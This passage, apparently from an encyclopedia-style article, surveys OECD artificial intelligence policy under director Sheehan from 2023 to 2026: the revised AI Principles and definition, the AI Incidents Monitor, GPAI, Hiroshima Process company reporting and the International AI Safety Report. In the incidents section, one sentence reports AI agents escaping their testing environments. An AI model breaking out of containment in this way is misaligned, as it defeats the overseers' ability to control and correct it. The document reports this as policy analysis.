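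This is close to the Outlook's executive summary, in places word for word, so it is better evidence of the position he represents than of a view he reached on his own. The OECD also held this position before he became director, having recommended a proportionate approach to risk in research in 2022. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *New Trends in Science, Technology and Innovation Policy Promoted by the OECD* (2026), a summary of the February seminar, adds that governments should avoid discriminating by nationality and should harmonise their rules, but it does not separate Sheehan's remarks from those of Colecchia, who spoke alongside him.

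Less is known about whether the new measures work. Britain and the United States have begun to evaluate some of theirs, according to Colecchia's slides for the same seminar, published by the OECD (2026). The Global Science Forum has brought together 33 experts from 19 countries for a project on research security and integrity. They are studying, among other questions, how to measure the effects of such policies, including unintended ones.

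## Artificial intelligence policy during his directorship, 2023 to 2026

When Sheehan became director in July 2023, the OECD had been working on artificial intelligence (AI) for seven years. Ministers had adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence on 22 May 2019, after preparatory work by more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, according to a report to ministers on how countries had applied it (OECD, 2024). G20 leaders endorsed principles based on the Recommendation in June 2019.

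At the core of the Recommendation are five principles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet.
2. Human-centred values and fairness: those who build and run AI should respect human rights, democratic values and the rule of law.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to understand and challenge its results.
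4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly throughout their life, even under foreseeable misuse.
5. Accountability: the people and organisations behind a system should answer for how it works.

The next five are recommendations to governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The OECD calls all ten the AI Principles, though Sheehan has used the name for the first five.

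Sheehan's contribution to the AI work is hard to separate from those of Plonk, his deputy for digital policy, and Karine Perset, who headed the staff unit that did much of it.

### A new definition of an AI system

On 8 November 2023 the OECD's Council revised the Recommendation's definition of an AI system. The new definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. Systems may differ in how independently they operate and how much they adapt after release.

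Several of the changes responded to generative AI, which produces text, images and other material. The word "content" made it clear that the Recommendation applied to such systems. The Council also specified that a system's objectives may be implicit, which fits a language model that has learned from large amounts of text without anyone writing down its goals. The word "infers" distinguishes AI from ordinary software. Sheehan made the same distinction in an interview with Japan SPOTLIGHT on 28 March 2024, contrasting AI with word processors and spreadsheets, which do not learn from new data.

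The European Union was then finishing its AI Act, and Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the Act to use the new wording. According to the OECD, both the Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI did so. A legal definition determines which products a law covers, so a company selling in several countries can comply more easily if their laws start from the same one. The definition is very broad. It covers machine learning and older knowledge-based techniques, and it does not separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, so legislators still have to do that themselves.

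### Collecting AI incidents from the news

The OECD launched its AI Incidents Monitor at the Paris Peace Forum the same month. The monitor is a public database of cases in which AI has caused harm or could have. The OECD calls actual harms "incidents" and potential ones "hazards", according to The Living Library's summary of an OECD paper on definitions.

The database depends on Event Registry, a platform that collects news worldwide and groups articles about the same event. An AI system picks out the events that involve AI, and the OECD then classifies them by country, sector, severity, type of harm and the people affected. The size of the news feed is uncertain. The OECD's launch announcement gave figures of 150,000 news sources and more than a million stories a day, while *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives 150,000 articles a day. Either the feed has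 shrunk or the OECD mixed up sources and articles on one of the pages.

Sheehan said the monitor would give governments a better sense of how often such events happen, what kinds there are and where they occur. It is less suited to measuring how often they happen, because it misses harms that no journalist reports, and a rise in the count may only mean that editors have become more interested in AI. The method also changed in November 2024, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, so it is risky to compare totals from before and after. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* makes suitably modest claims, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent.

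The monitor is more useful as a record of particular cases. In the OECD post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published in December 2026, three outside experts, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, linked to one of its October entries when they wrote about AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. They argued that there is too little historical evidence on many new AI risks to estimate how likely or severe they are. They wanted governments to reduce society's vulnerabilities without waiting for better estimates.

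### The 2024 revision of the Principles

Ministers adopted a broader revision of the Recommendation on 3 May 2024. Sheehan had said in March that the principles had "held up very well at the high level", but that generative AI had increased concerns about false information and job losses. The revision kept the five principles and added to each. The table compares the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with the 2019 version.

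| Principle | Main changes in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Growth and well-being | Environmental sustainability becomes an explicit goal |
| Values and fairness | The heading now names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy; new text on misinformation and on deliberate or accidental misuse |
| Transparency | More detail on what to disclose, including a system's capabilities and limitations |
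| Robustness and safety | Ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways; protection of information integrity |
| Accountability | Fuller text on tracing data and decisions and on managing risk, including with suppliers and users |

The new clause on overriding a system is probably the most important for safety, because it concerns what operators can do after something has gone wrong. But it applies only "as appropriate", and the clause on information integrity applies only where technically feasible. Similar qualifications appear throughout the text. They help explain how 47 adherents, including the EU, could support it, but they also make it hard to show that anyone has broken it.

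The revision came from the Digital Policy Committee, which must report to the Council by 2029 on how countries are applying the text.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020 as a separate initiative to run research and pilot projects on responsible AI. The OECD provided its secretariat. In March 2024, Sheehan counted 29 member countries, 23 of which also belonged to the OECD. The other six were Argentina, Brazil, India (the chair), Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

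Later that year the two bodies combined their AI work under the GPAI name, in what the OECD calls an integrated partnership. They had largely the same members, so the merger presumably reduced duplication. It also gave the OECD a regular way to work with large countries outside its membership. Sheehan had similarly described the partnership before the merger as a way to extend the influence of the AI Principles. China belonged to neither body, so the combined group still did not include one of the main developers of AI.

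### Company reports under the Hiroshima AI Process

In May 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process to deal with generative AI. By December, G7 leaders had endorsed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code sets out 11 actions.

In March 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the application of its Hiroshima AI code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Sheehan said that month that his staff were considering how companies could demonstrate compliance in the same way wherever they operated. After a pilot, the OECD launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft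 and OpenAI among the companies that promised to take part.

Organisations answer a common set of questions about how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, govern their AI work, handle incidents, conduct safety research and label AI-generated material. The OECD publishes their answers. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first 20 reports. Twenty-five organisations had published reports by May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

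According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations reported attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, and those with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society. Consumer companies tended to publish documents about their models, while firms selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Watermarks and other technical means of tracing AI-generated content were still rare outside some large firms.

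The OECD (2025) announced in a press release that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That claim is too strong for the evidence, which consists of companies' own reports of what they do, and companies with poor practices could choose not to report. The reports can show which safeguards developers consider normal, and they give outsiders a public statement to hold a company to, but they cannot establish that the safeguards work.

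Comparison is also difficult because the participants ranged from builders of the largest models to small teams adapting existing ones. They strongly objected to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalize honesty and discourage others from taking part. This is a fair concern in a voluntary scheme, but without comparison, a company that reports weak safeguards faces less pressure to improve them.

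Sheehan made his main public statement on the scheme when that release came out in September 2025. He said transparency was key to building trust in AI and speeding its adoption, and that voluntary reporting could spread good practice and reduce "regulatory fragmentation". His argument was largely economic, and he expected smaller firms to be among those that benefited.

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application builders and users, and it covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had reported in the first round, were not on the list but could still report later. Wider participation will show more about how ordinary organisations use AI, but for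 the most serious risks, reports from the few companies building the most capable models matter far more than the number of participants.

### Guidance for businesses and governments

Some governments told the OECD in its 2024 review that the AI Principles were too general to turn into practical measures. They also reported shortages of money and technical knowledge, and asked for detailed guidelines, training and examples from other countries. Two publications in 2026 partly met these requests.

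In February, the OECD presented its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which is for businesses. Due diligence here means looking for harm a company might cause or contribute to, including through its suppliers and customers, and acting to prevent it. The guidance builds on the accountability principle, which since 2024 has called for responsible business conduct and co-operation along the supply chain.

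The AI Policy Toolkit followed in June. Government officials use it to map their existing policies, choose priorities and look up what other countries have done. It should be most useful to countries without a large AI staff. Both publications are too recent for much evidence of their effects, and neither is binding.

### Sheehan's views on AI

The *Japan SPOTLIGHT* interview is the fullest statement of Sheehan's views on AI. He spoke as an OECD official, so much of it is also the organisation's position. He wanted governments to promote AI while limiting its risks. He said they should put up guardrails but also build the road, by which he meant continuing to invest in research and creating an environment where useful systems could spread.

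He expected AI to bring benefits mainly in health care, education, science and productivity. He said some software engineers were completing specific tasks in less than half the time. An OECD survey of 7,000 employers and workers, together with case studies, had so far found that firms usually reorganised work around AI and did not cut staff. He acknowledged that people worried about longer-term job losses and called for retraining. The survey predates the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. The directorate studied these agents in *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), which draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use them.

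He named misinformation, wider inequality and "fundamental safety risks" among the risks. He was concerned about AI systems with significant control over important infrastructure or decisions. He did not say which uses governments should forbid, or how much control would be too much.

Sheehan thought a single set of regulations for all countries would be hard to achieve. He preferred "interoperable" rules, which differ between countries but share terms and methods, so that a company can follow several sets without starting again each time. He hoped the AI Principles would provide the common ground. He described global consensus as an ambition, because some countries have different values, and the OECD worked first with those that shared its approach. Interoperability is a realistic aim for an organisation that cannot impose rules, though shared terms would not stop a country from choosing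 much weaker protections than its neighbours.

### Principles without enforcement

The interviewer asked whether the AI Principles, which have no enforcement mechanism, amounted to a kind of peer review. Sheehan agreed that the OECD had no formal means of enforcement. He said that countries report on what they are doing and review it together, and that they can also write the principles into their own laws, which courts and regulators then enforce.

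The first answer is the weaker one. His main example of peer review was the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, a website whose database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions in January 2024. Officials in each jurisdiction are invited twice a year to report on their own policies. This makes the policies public but is less demanding than a full country review, which the OECD was preparing on AI for Germany and Egypt. The 2024 assessment also included a questionnaire. Although 46 countries had adopted the Recommendation by then, only 17 respondents answered the question about the opportunities of advanced AI, and only seven answered the one about risks.

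The OECD has since added an index that assesses countries' progress in applying the Recommendation. In the technical paper on the index, the OECD credits Sheehan and Plonk with "strategic direction, input and review". An index could put more pressure on governments than a database, because it makes it easier to see which countries are falling behind.

Sheehan's second answer has better support. The EU AI Act is binding, and its definition of an AI system came from the OECD. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the principles for their national strategies. Still, what was most clearly borrowed is a definition, which imposes no duty by itself. European legislators chose to create the Act's duties, and the OECD does not penalize governments that prefer not to legislate.

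The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on its AI website, defends the non-binding approach because it lets each country adapt the principles to its own circumstances and pace. The approach has also allowed quick agreement. By contrast, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and two years later Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the council's parliamentary assembly, was still urging states to ratify it so that it could enter into force. Several governments nevertheless told the OECD that the principles alone might not be enough to deal with AI's risks and that regulation was also needed. Sheehan's reply is a convincing account of how the principles influence willing governments, but the principles offer little protection against an unwilling government or company.

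### The International AI Safety Report

Sheehan also had a part in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways to reduce them. Governments commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and independent experts write it.

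An Expert Advisory Panel advises the chair. Governments nominate most of its members, and the OECD, the EU and the United Nations nominate one each. The panel gives technical feedback on drafts, and the writers use it where they think it appropriate. Neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. Membership is therefore no evidence that a panel member wrote any passage or agrees with every finding.

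Sheehan was the OECD's panel member for the first full *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, and is named in its contributor list (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). By 4 July 2025 the OECD's member was Plonk, according to the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The contributor list of the second report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also names her (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

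The OECD contributed research to the second report as well. In November 2024 Bengio presented a draft of the first report to the OECD's expert group on the future of AI. At that meeting, the group settled on scenarios as its main contribution (OECD, 2024). Some would use the best available evidence to set out what AI systems might become able to do, and when. In his foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio wrote that the team had drawn on new research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI systems began to speed up AI research.
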